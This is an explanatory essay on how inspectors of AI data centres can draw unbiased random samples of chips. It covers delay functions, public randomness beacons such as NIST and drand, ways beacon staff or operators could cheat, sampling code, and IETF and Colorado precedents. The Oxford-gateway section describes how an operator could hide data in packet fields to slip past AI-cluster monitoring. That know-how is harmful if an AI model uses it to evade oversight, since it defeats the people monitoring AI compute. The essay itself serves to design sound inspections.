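A verifiable delay function takes a long time to compute, even with many computers working in parallel, but anyone can check the answer quickly. One type repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors nobody knows. Each squaring starts from the previous result, so the steps can't be done in parallel.

In a design called Unicorn, the participants publish their strings openly during a fixed period. The protocol hashes the strings together and runs the hash through the delay function. If the computation takes long enough, nobody can learn the result before the period ends, so the last participant can't tell whether contributing or staying silent would help. The participants therefore don't need to commit to their strings beforehand.

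The delay has to allow for an operator with unusually fast hardware. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) uses records for overclocked processors to give a reasonable upper estimate of ten times the speed of ordinary equipment. If the period for contributions lasts ten minutes, the computation should therefore take more than 100 minutes on an ordinary computer.

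*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) found that proposed delays of a few seconds were often too short to make such an attack unprofitable, under plausible assumptions about hardware costs and rewards. Inspectors have an easier task than a blockchain because they can wait for hours. But the price of fast hardware may not deter an operator, since hiding a forbidden run could be worth far more.

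A long delay creates a different problem by giving a faster operator advance notice of the sample. If a computation takes the inspector 100 minutes, an operator ten times faster would finish it in ten and know the sample 90 minutes before the inspector. The operator couldn't change the selection, but it could start preparing the chosen chips.

*Bicorn*, by Choi, Arun and colleagues, avoids the slow computation when everyone cooperates. Each participant chooses a secret exponent α and publishes *c* = *g*^α, where *g* is a public number and all the arithmetic is modular. The setup also provides *h* = *g*^(2^*t*), where *t* sets the length of the delay. Once a participant reveals α, everyone can immediately compute its contribution, *h*^α. If it refuses, anyone can compute the same value more slowly, as *c*^(2^*t*), by squaring *c* repeatedly. Refusing therefore only delays the result.

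The last participant to publish could choose its *c* to cancel out everyone else's and fix the result in advance. One of the three solutions in *Bicorn* is for everyone to publish a hash of *c* first. Another is for each participant to publish a proof that it knows its α. The others then have to check every proof, even if everyone reveals their α. If they checked the proofs only after someone refused to reveal α, a cheat could attach a faulty proof and then choose between two results by either revealing, which would keep its contribution in, or refusing, which would get it removed.

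For inspections, the main weakness is again that the operator can get a head start. An operator that refuses to reveal its exponent after seeing the inspector's knows the sample immediately, while the inspector has to wait for the slow computation. Making the operator reveal first removes this advantage. The two sides also have to create the large number together without either learning its factors, since anyone who knew them could skip the delay. For a draw between only two sides, this is much more complicated than using a slip of paper and a penalty.

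### The Oxford coin-flip device

One design for monitoring AI data centres already includes a coin-flip protocol. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, April 2026) proposes a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash all the traffic, and the inspector could later ask the operator to produce the data behind any hash.

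An operator might still hide messages in network packet fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as a connection's port number. Choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite these fields. Predictable replacements would make connections easier to hijack. If one side chose the replacements, it could use them to send hidden messages, so the two sides have to generate them jointly.

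Each side supplies its own number-generating device. The devices commit to values, reveal them and combine them, for instance by XOR. They do this in bulk before the packets arrive, so packets don't have to wait, and the gateway uses the numbers strictly in order. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the outgoing signal, so each can check that the gateway used the agreed numbers. Neither side has to trust the other's processor, which matters because a hidden flaw in a chip is very hard to rule out.

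The design uses these random numbers to clean network packets, not to sample chips or even to choose which hashes to challenge. The inspector alone makes that choice. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, but they describe the proposal as conceptual and say it still needs testing.

The two-device arrangement doesn't specify what happens if one device refuses to open a value. For packets, this gap is fairly small, because each number fills only one field and a device that kept refusing would soon run down the supply. The gap matters more in a draw of chips, where a single number determines the whole inspection. Inspectors could reuse the arrangement to sample chips, but they would need to add a rule about which device opens last and a penalty for failing to open.

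## Taking the random number from a public source

In a joint draw, whoever reveals their number last sees the result first and can refuse to finish. A randomness beacon prevents this because neither side has a number to reveal. The operator closes its list of chips, then the beacon publishes a random number at a pre-agreed time. But both sides have to trust the people who run the beacon not to leak the number early, choose it to favor someone or withhold it.

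The idea comes from *Transaction protection by beacons* (Rabin, 1983), which applied it to signing contracts by electronic mail. When two people sign this way, the first to sign is bound while the other can still walk away. Rabin's solution uses a beacon that emits random integers. The two people exchange signed promises that take effect only if the next integer matches a number they have agreed on, and they repeat this until one does. If the integers run from 1 to 100, someone who accepts a promise and withholds their own has only a 1% chance of gaining by it. Rabin noted that such transactions are provably impossible without a trusted intermediary. The beacon fills that role, and its staff don't need to know who is using it.

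### How the NIST beacon works

NIST started a prototype beacon in September 2013, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public random numbers would help people audit voting machines. The beacon moved to its present format, which has 21 fields per pulse, in 2018. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes this format so that other institutions can run compatible beacons.

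| Field | Contents | Use in a draw of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Address, version, cipher suite, period | Where the pulse is, which format and algorithms it uses, and the time between pulses (60,000 milliseconds at NIST) | Tells outsiders how to check it |
| 5. Certificate identifier | Hash of the certificate for the signing key | Shows whose key to check against |
| 6–7. Chain and pulse numbers | Counters that start at 1 | Identify the pulse |
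| 8. Time stamp | Earliest permitted release, in universal time | Lets the rule name a pulse in advance |
| 9. Local random value | Hash of the output of at least two random number generators | Helps combine several beacons |
| 10–12. External source, status and value | Hash of a public value from elsewhere, or zeros | Shows that nobody computed the pulse before that value appeared |
| 13–17. Previous, hour, day, month, year | Output values of earlier pulses | Link the pulses in a chain |
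| 18. Advance commitment | Hash of the next pulse's local random value | Fixes that value a minute ahead |
| 19. Status code | Flags for unusual events, such as a gap | Records outages |
| 20. Signature | Signature on fields 1 to 19 | Proves who issued the pulse |
| 21. Output value | Hash of fields 1 to 20, 512 bits long | Supplies the random number *R* |

The beacon's staff can't choose the output value directly, because it is a hash of everything else in the pulse. To influence it, they would have to change another field, sign the pulse again and check the new value.

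Each pulse contains the output value of the one before it, so altering an old pulse would change every later one, and anyone who had kept a later pulse would notice. The links to the first pulse of the hour, day, month and year make old pulses faster to check. Under the 2013 format, connecting a pulse from 2013 to one from 2018 meant going through more than two million pulses. Connecting pulses 50 years apart now takes fewer than 200, so a court reviewing an old inspection could easily check the random number used to choose the chips.

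Outsiders can verify the signature, the chain and the advance commitment, but not when the beacon's computer generated a number or who saw it first. Kelsey and colleagues therefore call the rules on these points promises. The beacon must not release a pulse before its time stamp or generate random values earlier than it needs them. If a pulse is late by more than a quarter of the period between pulses (15 seconds for NIST), the beacon must leave a gap in the chain instead of publishing it.

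NIST still labelled the service a beta and a prototype when it last updated the beacon's page, in February 2025. The format is also still a draft, although NIST had planned to publish the final version in 2022. An agreement that relied on this beacon alone would therefore depend on a service that NIST itself describes as unfinished.

### What dishonest beacon staff could do

#### Learn the number early and leak it

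Even an honest beacon's computer holds each local random value for up to two minutes before publishing it, because it needs the value to compute the previous pulse's commitment. Dishonest staff could see much further ahead. Kelsey and colleagues describe a beacon that ignores its random number generators and encrypts a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) with a secret key. The results look random, but an accomplice with the key can compute every future local value. An accomplice who can also get pulses signed in advance can predict the output values too.

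A hardware supplier could also hide a predictable generator inside a random one without the staff's involvement, as Bennett and Smolin point out in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*. The device would emit a few hundred truly random digits and then compute all later digits from them, so an accomplice who had recorded the first digits could predict the rest. Statistical tests would probably never reveal this.

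#### Steer the number

Staff can steer the output value by changing one field, requesting a new signature, hashing the result and repeating until they like the outcome. The advance commitment doesn't prevent this because it fixes only one local value. Each pulse also includes a new commitment to the next local value, which staff can vary freely.

Kelsey and colleagues estimate that a signing device capable of about a million signatures a minute would give a cheat control over 20 bits of the output. Computing a day's pulses in advance would add about ten more. Steering a draw of chips takes far fewer attempts. In the earlier example of 771 chips drawn from 100,000, finding a harmless selection takes about 2,400 attempts, or 40 signatures a second for one minute. Finding a selection that includes one particular chip takes about 130 attempts, or two a second.

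One defence is a signing device that enforces a delay between signatures. If it allowed one signature a second, staff working for a minute would have about a 2.5% chance of finding a harmless selection, but still a 37% chance of hitting a targeted chip. Staff could also start more than a minute before the draw, but only once the external value is known. For example, nobody can compute a pulse that contains tonight's lottery result before the lottery takes place.

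#### Skip a pulse

If beacon staff see that the coming pulse would select a chip from the forbidden run, they can withhold it. The next pulse will carry a flag marking the gap, but the flag doesn't show whether the gap was deliberate or caused by a power cut. If the rule is then to use the next pulse, the operator gets a second chance, as does a party that refuses to open its commitment in a joint draw.

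Staff could also sign two different pulses with the same time stamp and show one to the operator and the other to the inspector. This is the riskiest trick for them, because the two signatures together prove the fraud. The operator and the inspector should therefore each download the pulse and publish their copies.

### Other public sources

Other sources differ mainly in who could misuse them.

| Source | Who could know the number early | Who could steer it | Who could stop it |
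|---|---|---|---|
| National beacon (NIST, Chile, Brazil) | Its staff or a hardware supplier | Its staff | Its staff |
| drand | A large enough group of members | Nobody, once the key exists | A large enough group of members |
| University of Colorado beacon | Several institutions together | Several institutions together | Any institution whose part is essential |
| Certified quantum computer | Its owner | Its owner and the client together | Its owner or the client |
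| Lottery | Someone who has rigged the equipment | The same person | The lottery company |
| Public dice | Nobody | A skilled cheat in the room | Whoever runs the event |
| Market price | The last traders, by moments | Traders with enough money | The exchange |
| Bitcoin | The miner who finds the block | That miner, by discarding it | No single miner |

#### Chile and Brazil

In 2019, Kelsey and colleagues mentioned Chilean and Brazilian beacon projects that would use the NIST format. A beacon abroad has the same weaknesses as NIST's, but different people run it. When an American agency inspects an American company, staff at the University of Chile are less likely than NIST's staff to be under pressure from either. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has already used the Chilean beacon in an example.

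Neither the 2019 document nor NIST's project page shows whether the Chilean and Brazilian beacons were publishing reliably in 2026. Negotiators should watch several months of pulses before naming either beacon in an agreement.

#### drand

A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs drand, a beacon that doesn't depend on any one of them. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists 18 members, including Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation and University College London. The members produce each number with a threshold signature, which builds on the secret sharing described earlier.

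1. The members jointly create a secret key. Each ends up with one piece of it, and nobody ever sees the whole. They publish a matching public key.
2. For each round, every member hashes the round's number to get a value *H*, multiplies *H* by its piece and sends out the result, called a partial signature.
3. Anyone who collects enough partial signatures can combine them into the full signature that the whole key would have produced.
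4. Anyone can check the full signature against the public key.
5. The hash of the full signature is the round's random number.

In the earlier example of secret sharing, the secret was 5, the three pieces were 8, 11 and 14, and any two were enough to recover it. The partial signatures made with those pieces are 8*H*, 11*H* and 14*H*, and any two of them give the same result. The first two give 2 × 8*H* − 11*H* = 5*H*, and the last two give 3 × 11*H* − 2 × 14*H* = 5*H*. If *H* were an ordinary number, anyone could divide 8*H* by *H* to find the piece, so drand uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but undoing the multiplication is computationally infeasible.

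A member that stays silent therefore can't change the number, provided enough others respond. Cloudflare adds that any group smaller than the threshold can neither predict nor bias the signature. A group that reaches the threshold can compute every future number but can't change any of them, because the key and the round's number determine the result. This is an advantage over a NIST-style beacon, whose staff can try one pulse after another.

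Thresholds protect against dishonest members only if the software works. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw that let one member send commands to the others' servers. That member could have gradually removed the others from the group, lowered the threshold until its own servers were enough to meet it, and recovered the secret key. The flaw entered the software in June 2024. A member reported it in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. According to McClurg, an attack would have been obvious to many people, and nobody had carried one out on a major drand network. But reviewers had missed the flaw in a 70,000-line change, and the project had no money to reward people who found bugs.

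League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime for the main network over the 90 days to 28 February 2026, and the League of Entropy has grant milestones for maintaining it until the end of the year. The storage blockchain Filecoin relies on drand to choose who adds each block, so many people would notice if drand stopped. drand's test networks have been less steady. drand (2024) reported that three of them stopped for about 45 minutes in total when members redistributed the key, while a fourth stayed fairly stable. An earlier redistribution on one test network involved 12 servers and a threshold of seven, so seven colluding members could predict the output and six could stop it.

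#### Quantum sources

The University of Colorado's beacon uses physics to show that its numbers are newly generated. According to Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* (2025), a laser at NIST produces pairs of entangled photons, which travel through optical fibres to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station randomly selects how to measure its photon while the photon is on its way. Light takes about 0.4 microseconds to cross 110 metres, so information about one station's selection can't reach the other in time to affect its result. If the results match more often than any prearranged results could, they contain randomness that nobody could have written down beforehand.

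The stations repeat this 15 million times in about a minute. The university's computers then combine the results with the next number from another public beacon and reduce everything to 512 bits. Three institutions record the steps in five linked hash chains, so none can alter its part undetected. In a 40-day trial, the team ran the process more than 7,000 times, or about once every eight minutes. Each run had less than a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of falling short of perfect randomness.

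That figure matters less for inspections than it seems to, because ordinary generators are already random enough to choose chips. The danger is that somebody sees the number first or discards it, and the shared records help more with this than the photons do. Because NIST is involved, this beacon is not fully independent of NIST's own. Forty days is also a short record for a service that inspectors might need for years, and the published trial doesn't show how reliably the beacon ran in 2026.

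A quantum computer could have the added advantage that outsiders could check its randomness without controlling the equipment. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) describes the method. A client sends the computer a series of random quantum circuits (lists of operations), and the computer returns one string of bits for each. The client later simulates the circuits on conventional supercomputers to check whether they tend to produce those strings. If the strings score well enough, they must contain fresh randomness.

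This conclusion depends on a conjecture about how hard it is to tell such strings from uniformly random ones. The researchers also found that an earlier proof guaranteed an impossible amount of randomness in the worst case, and they replaced that guarantee with one about the average. Their experiment was an exchange between one client and one computer, not a beacon that publishes on a schedule. The computer's owner also sees the strings first and could refuse to return them. The method is worth following but isn't ready to use for a draw in 2026.

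#### Lotteries, dice, prices and blockchains

Everyday sources are easier to explain to the public. Millions of people watch a national lottery, and its organisers have their own reasons to keep it honest. A lottery that draws numbered balls in public is a better choice than one that uses a computer, because an insider could tamper with the computer. Eddie Tipton, the information security director of an American lottery association, hid code in the computers that drew the numbers so that he could predict them on certain dates. He pleaded guilty in 2017.

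A source also needs enough possible results. A single lottery digit was enough for the ten-chip example at the start, but it would be a poor seed for a real draw. The operator could try different salts in its list and check all ten digits for each. After about 115 million attempts, which a good graphics card could make within minutes, the operator would expect to find a list for which three of the ten digits select only harmless chips. Its chance of escape would rise from 0.04% to 30%. A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has almost 14 million results, so the same trick would help the operator very little.

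Election auditors roll dice in public because this leaves no time for the number to leak. But people who weren't in the room have to rely on witnesses or a video.

Market prices are a weaker choice. Changing a closing price by one cent produces a new selection after hashing, so a trader who can move the price can keep trying for a preferred selection until the market closes. Data providers may also round prices differently or correct them the next day, which would give either side grounds for a dispute.

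A draw could use the hash of a future Bitcoin block. The miner who finds the block sees the hash first and can discard the block, giving up a reward of 3.125 bitcoins. If a fair draw would let the operator escape 10% of the time, a miner working with the operator who had 10% of the network's computing power would raise that to about 11%, and one with 30% would raise it to nearly 14%. The gain is small, but losing the reward doesn't deter anyone with a forbidden training run to hide. Other blockchains may be easier to influence. Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025) warn that many of them generate random numbers in ways that allow grinding, and that the output from one period often becomes the seed for the next.

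### Combining sources

If several sources are used, a cheat has to corrupt more than one. Bennett and Smolin show that combining beacons by XOR gives a random result if at least one is honest and none can react to the others. They suggest placing the beacons so far apart that light could not carry one beacon's number to another in time for it to react. This is impractical on Earth, because light covers 10,000 kilometres in about 33 milliseconds, while the NIST format allows a pulse to be 15 seconds late.

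If numbers from several sources are combined with XOR, staff at the source that publishes last can choose a number that produces any result they want. Hashing the numbers together instead makes them search for a suitable number, but a computer can make 2,400 attempts almost instantly.

The advance commitments in the NIST format address this. To combine two beacons at noon, Kelsey and colleagues propose these steps.

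1. At 12:00, each beacon publishes a pulse with a commitment to its next local value. Users must have both pulses within 45 seconds.
2. At 12:01, each beacon publishes the value it committed to.
3. Users check that both values match their commitments and that the pulses link up.
4. They hash together the two noon output values, the two new local values and the hash of the published rule. The result is the seed.

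Neither beacon's staff can fit their value to the other's, because both have already committed. But one beacon's staff can see the other's value appear at 12:01 and still have 15 seconds to decide whether to fake a failure. The procedure abandons the attempt if a value is missing, so the problem of the last opener returns, with a beacon's staff in place of the operator. Kelsey and colleagues left to a later document the question of how to handle gaps when combining many beacons.

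Bennett and Smolin also describe a cruder method, taking turns between beacons, which works even if one beacon can react to the others. For chips, the inspector could draw 386 of the 771 with one source and 385 with another. If the operator had corrupted one source, the half drawn with the other source would still have about a 98% chance of including a chip from the forbidden run. Taking turns protects the inspector much better than the operator, because an inspector working with a corrupt source needs only one place in the sample to target a chip.

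#### Adding the two sides' own strings

The operator and the inspector may not want to rely on outsiders, however many there are. They can combine a beacon's number with their own random strings, which they commit to first, as in a joint draw. They then have to choose whether to open the strings before or after the beacon publishes its number, and either choice has a drawback.

If both sides reveal their strings before the pulse, neither knows the result yet, so neither has a reason to refuse. But the beacon's staff can then read both strings, and if they are colluding with one side, they can try different pulses until the combined result favors that side. If one side instead reveals its string after the pulse, the staff can't choose a pulse to fit a string they haven't seen, but that side can compute the result and then withhold its string.

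drand avoids most of this conflict, because its members can't adapt a number that the key has already fixed. Both sides can safely open before the chosen round. The remaining danger is that a group of members large enough to reach the threshold tells the operator the number in advance. If the operator also opened last, it would know the result and could refuse, so the agreement would still need a penalty for refusing.

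The two sides could also arrange for their strings to be revealed automatically. drand (2023) introduced a network called quicknet, which produces a number every three seconds and signs only the round's number. Since that message is known in advance, people can encrypt data so that a future round's signature unlocks it. Each side would first publish a hash of its string, then publish the string and salt encrypted for the same later round. When the signature appears, anyone can decrypt both sides' strings. A side could still encrypt nonsense, but it would have to do so before seeing the result, and the mismatch with its hash would expose it.

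### When the number does not arrive

Every source can fail, so the published rule has to say in advance what happens if it does. Otherwise someone has to decide after the failure, and that person can steer the draw. Kelsey and colleagues tell users to cover both a missing pulse and the end of a whole chain.

If the rule replaces a missing pulse with the next available one, beacon staff can skip a result they dislike and get another. Switching to a second source has the same flaw if staff can see their result before they decide whether to skip it. Using both sources every time fixes this, provided the source that nobody can alter is scheduled last. A rule for a draw at noon could read as follows:

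1. The random number is the hash of NIST's 12:00 pulse joined to the first quicknet round after 12:01.
2. The NIST pulse counts only if an agreed public archive has published a correctly signed copy by 12:00:45. Otherwise the word "missing" takes its place.
3. If the quicknet round is late, everyone waits for it.
4. If it has not appeared after seven days, the draw is void. The operator closes a new list, and a reserve source named in the agreement replaces drand.
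5. The parties publish a record of every failure, including those that didn't affect the result.

Under this rule, NIST's staff gain nothing by skipping or steering their pulse, because they have to act before 12:00:45, when they don't yet know the drand number that will be joined to it. A drand group that has reached the threshold knows its own number but can't change it and doesn't know NIST's. A cheat would have to corrupt both NIST and drand to control the draw.

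Waiting for drand is safe because an outage doesn't change the number. When enough members return, they can sign the missed round and get the value it would always have had, whereas a missed NIST pulse never appears. Members who stopped drand on purpose might learn the number during the wait and tell the operator. The operator couldn't change which chips were selected, but it could prepare them. A long delay should therefore count as a warning, even if the draw goes ahead.

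A source may also shut down permanently. In 2023 the League of Entropy replaced a drand network called fastnet because its signature function didn't comply with the standard. It considered shutting fastnet down at once or phasing it out over several months, but couldn't warn users because it didn't know who they were (drand, 2023). An inspection agreement could last for decades, so the parties should check each year that their sources are still running and replace any that are due to shut down before the next list closes.

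## Turning the random number into a list of chips

Once the random number has appeared and both sides have computed the seed, a short program turns the seed into positions on the declared list. Everyone who runs it on the same seed and the same list should get the same chips.

### The algorithm

Let *Z* be the seed, *n* the number of chips on the list and *m* the number the inspector will examine. Let *L* be the largest multiple of *n* that is no greater than 2^256. The program starts a counter, *i*, at zero and then repeats these steps.

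1. Join *i* to *Z* and hash the result with SHA-256.
2. Read the hash as a whole number, *X*, which lies between 0 and 2^256 − 1.
3. If *X* is *L* or more, discard it and go to step 6.
4. Divide *X* by *n*, take the remainder and add one. This gives a position on the list.
5. If the position is new, add it to the sample. If it has come up before, skip it.
6. Stop if the sample has *m* positions. Otherwise add one to *i* and return to step 1.

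This gives every chip the same chance. A weighted draw would instead give each chip a range of numbers, wider for some chips than for others.

Drawing 771 chips from 100,000 takes about 774 hashes, because about three positions come up twice. A program that did not replace repeats would usually leave the inspector a few chips short.

Eastlake's method for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, avoids repeats differently. His program removes each chosen name from the list, so it divides the second hash by *n* − 1, the third by *n* − 2, and so on. This is equally fair, but skipping repeats is easier to check on a long list because every chip keeps its original number.

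A program that starts from a 256-bit seed can't make every set of 771 chips equally likely, because reaching every possible set would take a seed of about 6,500 bits. Eastlake accepts a similar shortfall when choosing a committee of ten from a pool of 120. Reaching every possible committee takes 47 bits, but he considers 40 enough because each person's chance of being chosen hardly changes. The missing sets don't help an operator, because it could identify them only by trying the 2^256 possible seeds.

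### Why step 3 discards some numbers

Suppose the list has ten chips and the program uses 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. When these numbers are divided by ten, two of them leave each of the remainders 0 to 5 (0 and 10 both leave 0, for example), but only one leaves each of the remainders 6 to 9. Chips 1 to 6 therefore each have a 2 in 16 chance of selection, and chips 7 to 10 each have a 1 in 16 chance.

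An operator could exploit this by using chips from the end of the list for its forbidden run. If it used two such chips, its risk of being caught would fall from 20% to 12.5%. Discarding the numbers 10 to 15 removes the bias, since each chip then has one number. The program discards 6 of the 16 possible numbers, so it needs 1.6 attempts on average to get a usable one.

Longer numbers shrink the bias even without step 3.

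| Number | Chips on the list | Numbers for each favoured position | Numbers for each other position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 10 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 32 bits | 200 | 21,474,837 | 21,474,836 | 0.000005% |
| 32 bits | 100,000 | 42,950 | 42,949 | 0.002% |

In the last case, the first 67,296 positions are more likely to be chosen. If an operator put all 1,000 chips from a forbidden run in the other positions, its chance of escape, about 1 in 2,400, would grow by roughly a hundredth of one per cent. With a full 256-bit hash, the difference between positions is about 1 in 10^72. Eastlake omits step 3 and relies on the length of the hash, which is reasonable.

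Keeping the step adds almost no work and avoids arguments over how small a bias is acceptable. But with 256-bit hashes it will never discard anything in practice, so a mistake in that part of the code could go unnoticed for years. Programmers should test it with short numbers, such as the 4-bit ones above.

### Details that change the answer

Two honest people can follow the same rule and select different chips. If they discover this after the random number is known, whoever settles the disagreement chooses between the two selections.

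One source of trouble is that programs can read the same bytes in different orders. A computer stores the seed 4,827 from the earlier examples as two bytes, 18 and 219, since 18 × 256 + 219 = 4,827. A program that reads them in the opposite order gets 219 × 256 + 18 = 56,082. In the ten-chip example, the first reading selects chip 8 and the second selects chip 3. The rule has to specify the byte order for reading the hash and for writing the counter.

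Time zones matter because a beacon publishes a new number at least once a minute. NIST stamps its pulses in universal time, and noon in Washington comes four or five hours after noon universal time, so "the noon pulse" could mean either of two numbers. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries by date alone. This did little harm because each lottery publishes its results under its own local date, but the American draw of 8 July took place when it was already 9 July in Europe and New Zealand.

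Rounding caused a subtler problem in 2006, when the IETF used the trading volumes of 12 companies' shares as its random input. The newspaper gave volumes in hundreds of shares but the program used thousands, so Lange (2006), who ran the draw, rounded 94.5 to 95 and 22.5 to 23. Some software rounds halves to the nearest even number, which would have given 94 and 22. Unless the rule says how to round halves, whoever does the rounding can choose among four seeds when two figures end in a half.

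Even a careful specification can contradict itself. In an unfinished 2024 revision of his method, Eastlake puts a full stop after every whole number before hashing, but his table of examples shows 42 without one. Anyone who copied the table would hash a different string and select different people. He makes the published code authoritative in case of doubt, and an agreement on chips should do the same.

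The parties should also publish a worked test example before the draw, with an invented seed, a practice list, the first few hashes and the positions they produce. Ideally, each side writes its own program and both get the same answers. The test should include loading the list, because a test of the arithmetic alone would miss errors like the two made in a 2022 IETF draw. Rich Salz announced a committee and then had to withdraw it because nobody could repeat his result. In the IETF's *NomCom selection is wrong* (2022), he reported that he had not sorted the list and that the numbering was off by one.

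Salz's wrong list was harder to spot because the IETF computes its seed only from lottery numbers. If the seed also depends on the list commitment, as in the procedure for chips, someone with the wrong list gets a different seed, and the two sides can notice the mismatch before they compute any positions.

### Dice and ballots in Colorado

After every statewide election, Colorado officials check the count by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the voting machines' records. Each county first hashes two files and uploads them to the state's audit software: a manifest of where the ballots are and a record of how the machines read each ballot. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) also require counties to hash and upload the files from their machine tests, which they can use to rehearse.

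According to Verified Voting, an American election-security organisation, Colorado creates the seed at a public meeting on the thirteenth day after the election. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2025 to produce 20 digits. Staff enter the seed into the audit software, whose code is public, and the software selects the ballots.

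Officials also have to fix the order of the digits. If they threw all 20 dice at once, they could usually read them in more than a trillion orders, each giving a different seed. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2024) avoids this by having staff roll the digits one at a time.

Before the dice roll, the county supplies two files, one giving each ballot's location and the other giving the machine's reading of it. These files correspond to the two layers of a chip's entry on the declared list.

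### The IETF's committee

The IETF randomly chooses the ten voting members of its nominating committee each year, using the method Eastlake published in 2004 as RFC 3797. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows a complete draw from July 2026.

The chair started with a numbered list of 168 volunteers and the results of four lotteries. He sorted each lottery's numbers from lowest to highest, because lotteries sometimes report them in the order drawn, and joined them in one string. To pick each name, the program hashed this string with a counter at both ends and divided the hash by the number of people left on the list. The chair needed 13 names to fill ten places, because the committee may have only two members from the same employer and he had to pass over three people from Huawei. He published the string and all 13 hashes and gave people a week to object.

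Passing over the three left no room for favouritism, because the limit was in the rules and their employers were on record. In 2006, by contrast, the chair had to use his own judgement, which led to a public argument.

#### The disputed draw of 2006

In August 2006 the chair, Andrew Lange, drew ten members from a list of 69. At the end of the month he cancelled the result and announced a new draw. The mailing-list thread *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006) includes his two reasons.

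The first was that he had published the list late. He had given staff time to check the cases of volunteers who disputed being found ineligible, and then his message had got stuck in a queue. The second was that the list included a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, who was not allowed to serve. That person was number 8 on the list and was not drawn as one of the ten members or six reserves.

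Lange removed the name and ran the program again with the share volumes for 31 August. Only two of the original ten members were selected again. Richard Shockey, who had started the thread by demanding a full explanation, was one of the eight who lost their places.

Most of those who objected thought the ineligible name did not justify a new draw. Michael StJohns pointed out that the chair could have skipped that person and taken the next one, which was why the program printed 16 names. Eastlake noted that his own guidelines recommend this, because one doubtful name can then change at most one selection. Henrik (2006), replying to him, explained that a dishonest chair could abuse resets by deliberately listing an ineligible person, looking at the result, and "discovering" the mistake only if the result was unwelcome.

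The late list was a more serious fault because, as the blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) noted, whoever compiled it could have biased the selection. Lange had sorted the names alphabetically, so he couldn't have rearranged them. But he had still been deciding who belonged on the list, and adding or removing a single name can change every selection. Brian Carpenter, then the IETF's chair, argued that only a reset could ensure the selection was unbiased. If the list closed after the share volumes were known, he was right that the draw needed a new random number.

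The reset was a problem because everyone already knew who had won. Phillip Hallam-Baker warned that the leadership could use the precedent to keep particular people off the committee. Ned Freed proposed never redrawing once a person with any discretion has seen the result. After trading closed on 31 August, anyone could compute both committees, so cancelling the reset became suspect too. A participant in the same thread argued that going back would now do more harm than good. Eastlake doubted that any rule could remove the chair's discretion entirely, since nobody can foresee every accident.

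An agreement on chips can meet both Carpenter's concern and Freed's by cancelling the draw if the list commitment has not reached the public archive by the deadline. The cancellation happens before the random number exists, so nobody cancels a result they have seen. Missing the deadline should carry the same penalty as refusing to open a commitment, or an operator could postpone inspections indefinitely.

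#### Correcting a draw without repeating it

Salz's mistake in 2022 was in some ways worse than Lange's, because he had already welcomed people to the committee who had not been selected. But it led to much less argument. About six hours after withdrawing the first result, he ran the same algorithm on the list he had posted two weeks earlier, and several people confirmed the outcome, according to the IETF's *Corrected announcement of NomCom members* (2022). The list and the lottery numbers were already public, so he had no choice about the result.

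A few days later, Salz learned that the list had left out about seven eligible people who had volunteered while registering for a meeting. In *Registration/volunteer gap* (2022), he promised a fix for the following year and let the result stand.

### Rules for exceptions

NIST warns that a selected item may turn out to be unavailable and that it is hard to foresee every such failure. The main cases for chips are listed below.

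| What happens | What the inspector does |
|---|---|
| The chip is busy | Examines it anyway, after the operator stops or moves the job |
| The chip is in repair | Examines it wherever it is |
| The chip is broken | Examines the broken chip, and adds a reserve if its identity or records are unreadable |
| The chip is missing | Records a failed check and adds a reserve |
| The entry is a duplicate or describes no real chip | Skips it, adds a reserve and investigates the error separately |
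| The list left out a chip | Examines that chip as well as the sample |
| Someone made a mistake in the calculation | Repeats it with the same list and the same random number |
| Something nobody foresaw | Keeps the original sample and, if necessary, adds a second one |

Being busy can't be an excuse, because the operator decides which chips are busy. For the same reason, when a selected chip is unavailable, the inspector should examine a reserve but keep the unavailable chip on the record. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run, and that the inspector accepts some claims that selected chips are broken and examines reserves instead. The operator would use these excuses for chips that took part in the run. Its chance of escape would rise from 0.04% with no excuses to about 0.4% with one, 5% with three, and 21% with five.

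Since real failures are rare, the agreement could tolerate one failure if the operator had logged it before the draw, and treat any more as grounds for a wider inspection.

#### Reserves

The simplest way to get reserves is to let the program run past 771, for example to 800, and use the extra positions in order. In 2015 the IETF's chair needed an eleventh person after one of the ten withdrew, and the IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) announced a "re-run" with the same algorithm and seeds. This was harmless, but "re-run" sounds like a second draw, and publishing the reserves with the original result would have avoided the term.

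Making the order of reserves public has a drawback. In 2022, when Salz had to replace a member he couldn't reach, the eleventh and thirteenth people declined, the twelfth was ineligible, and the fourteenth took the place (*Next steps after objection resolution*, 2022). Eastlake notes in his 2024 revision that someone who declines in this situation is in effect handing the place to a known person. An operator that declares a chip broken could likewise see which chip would replace it.

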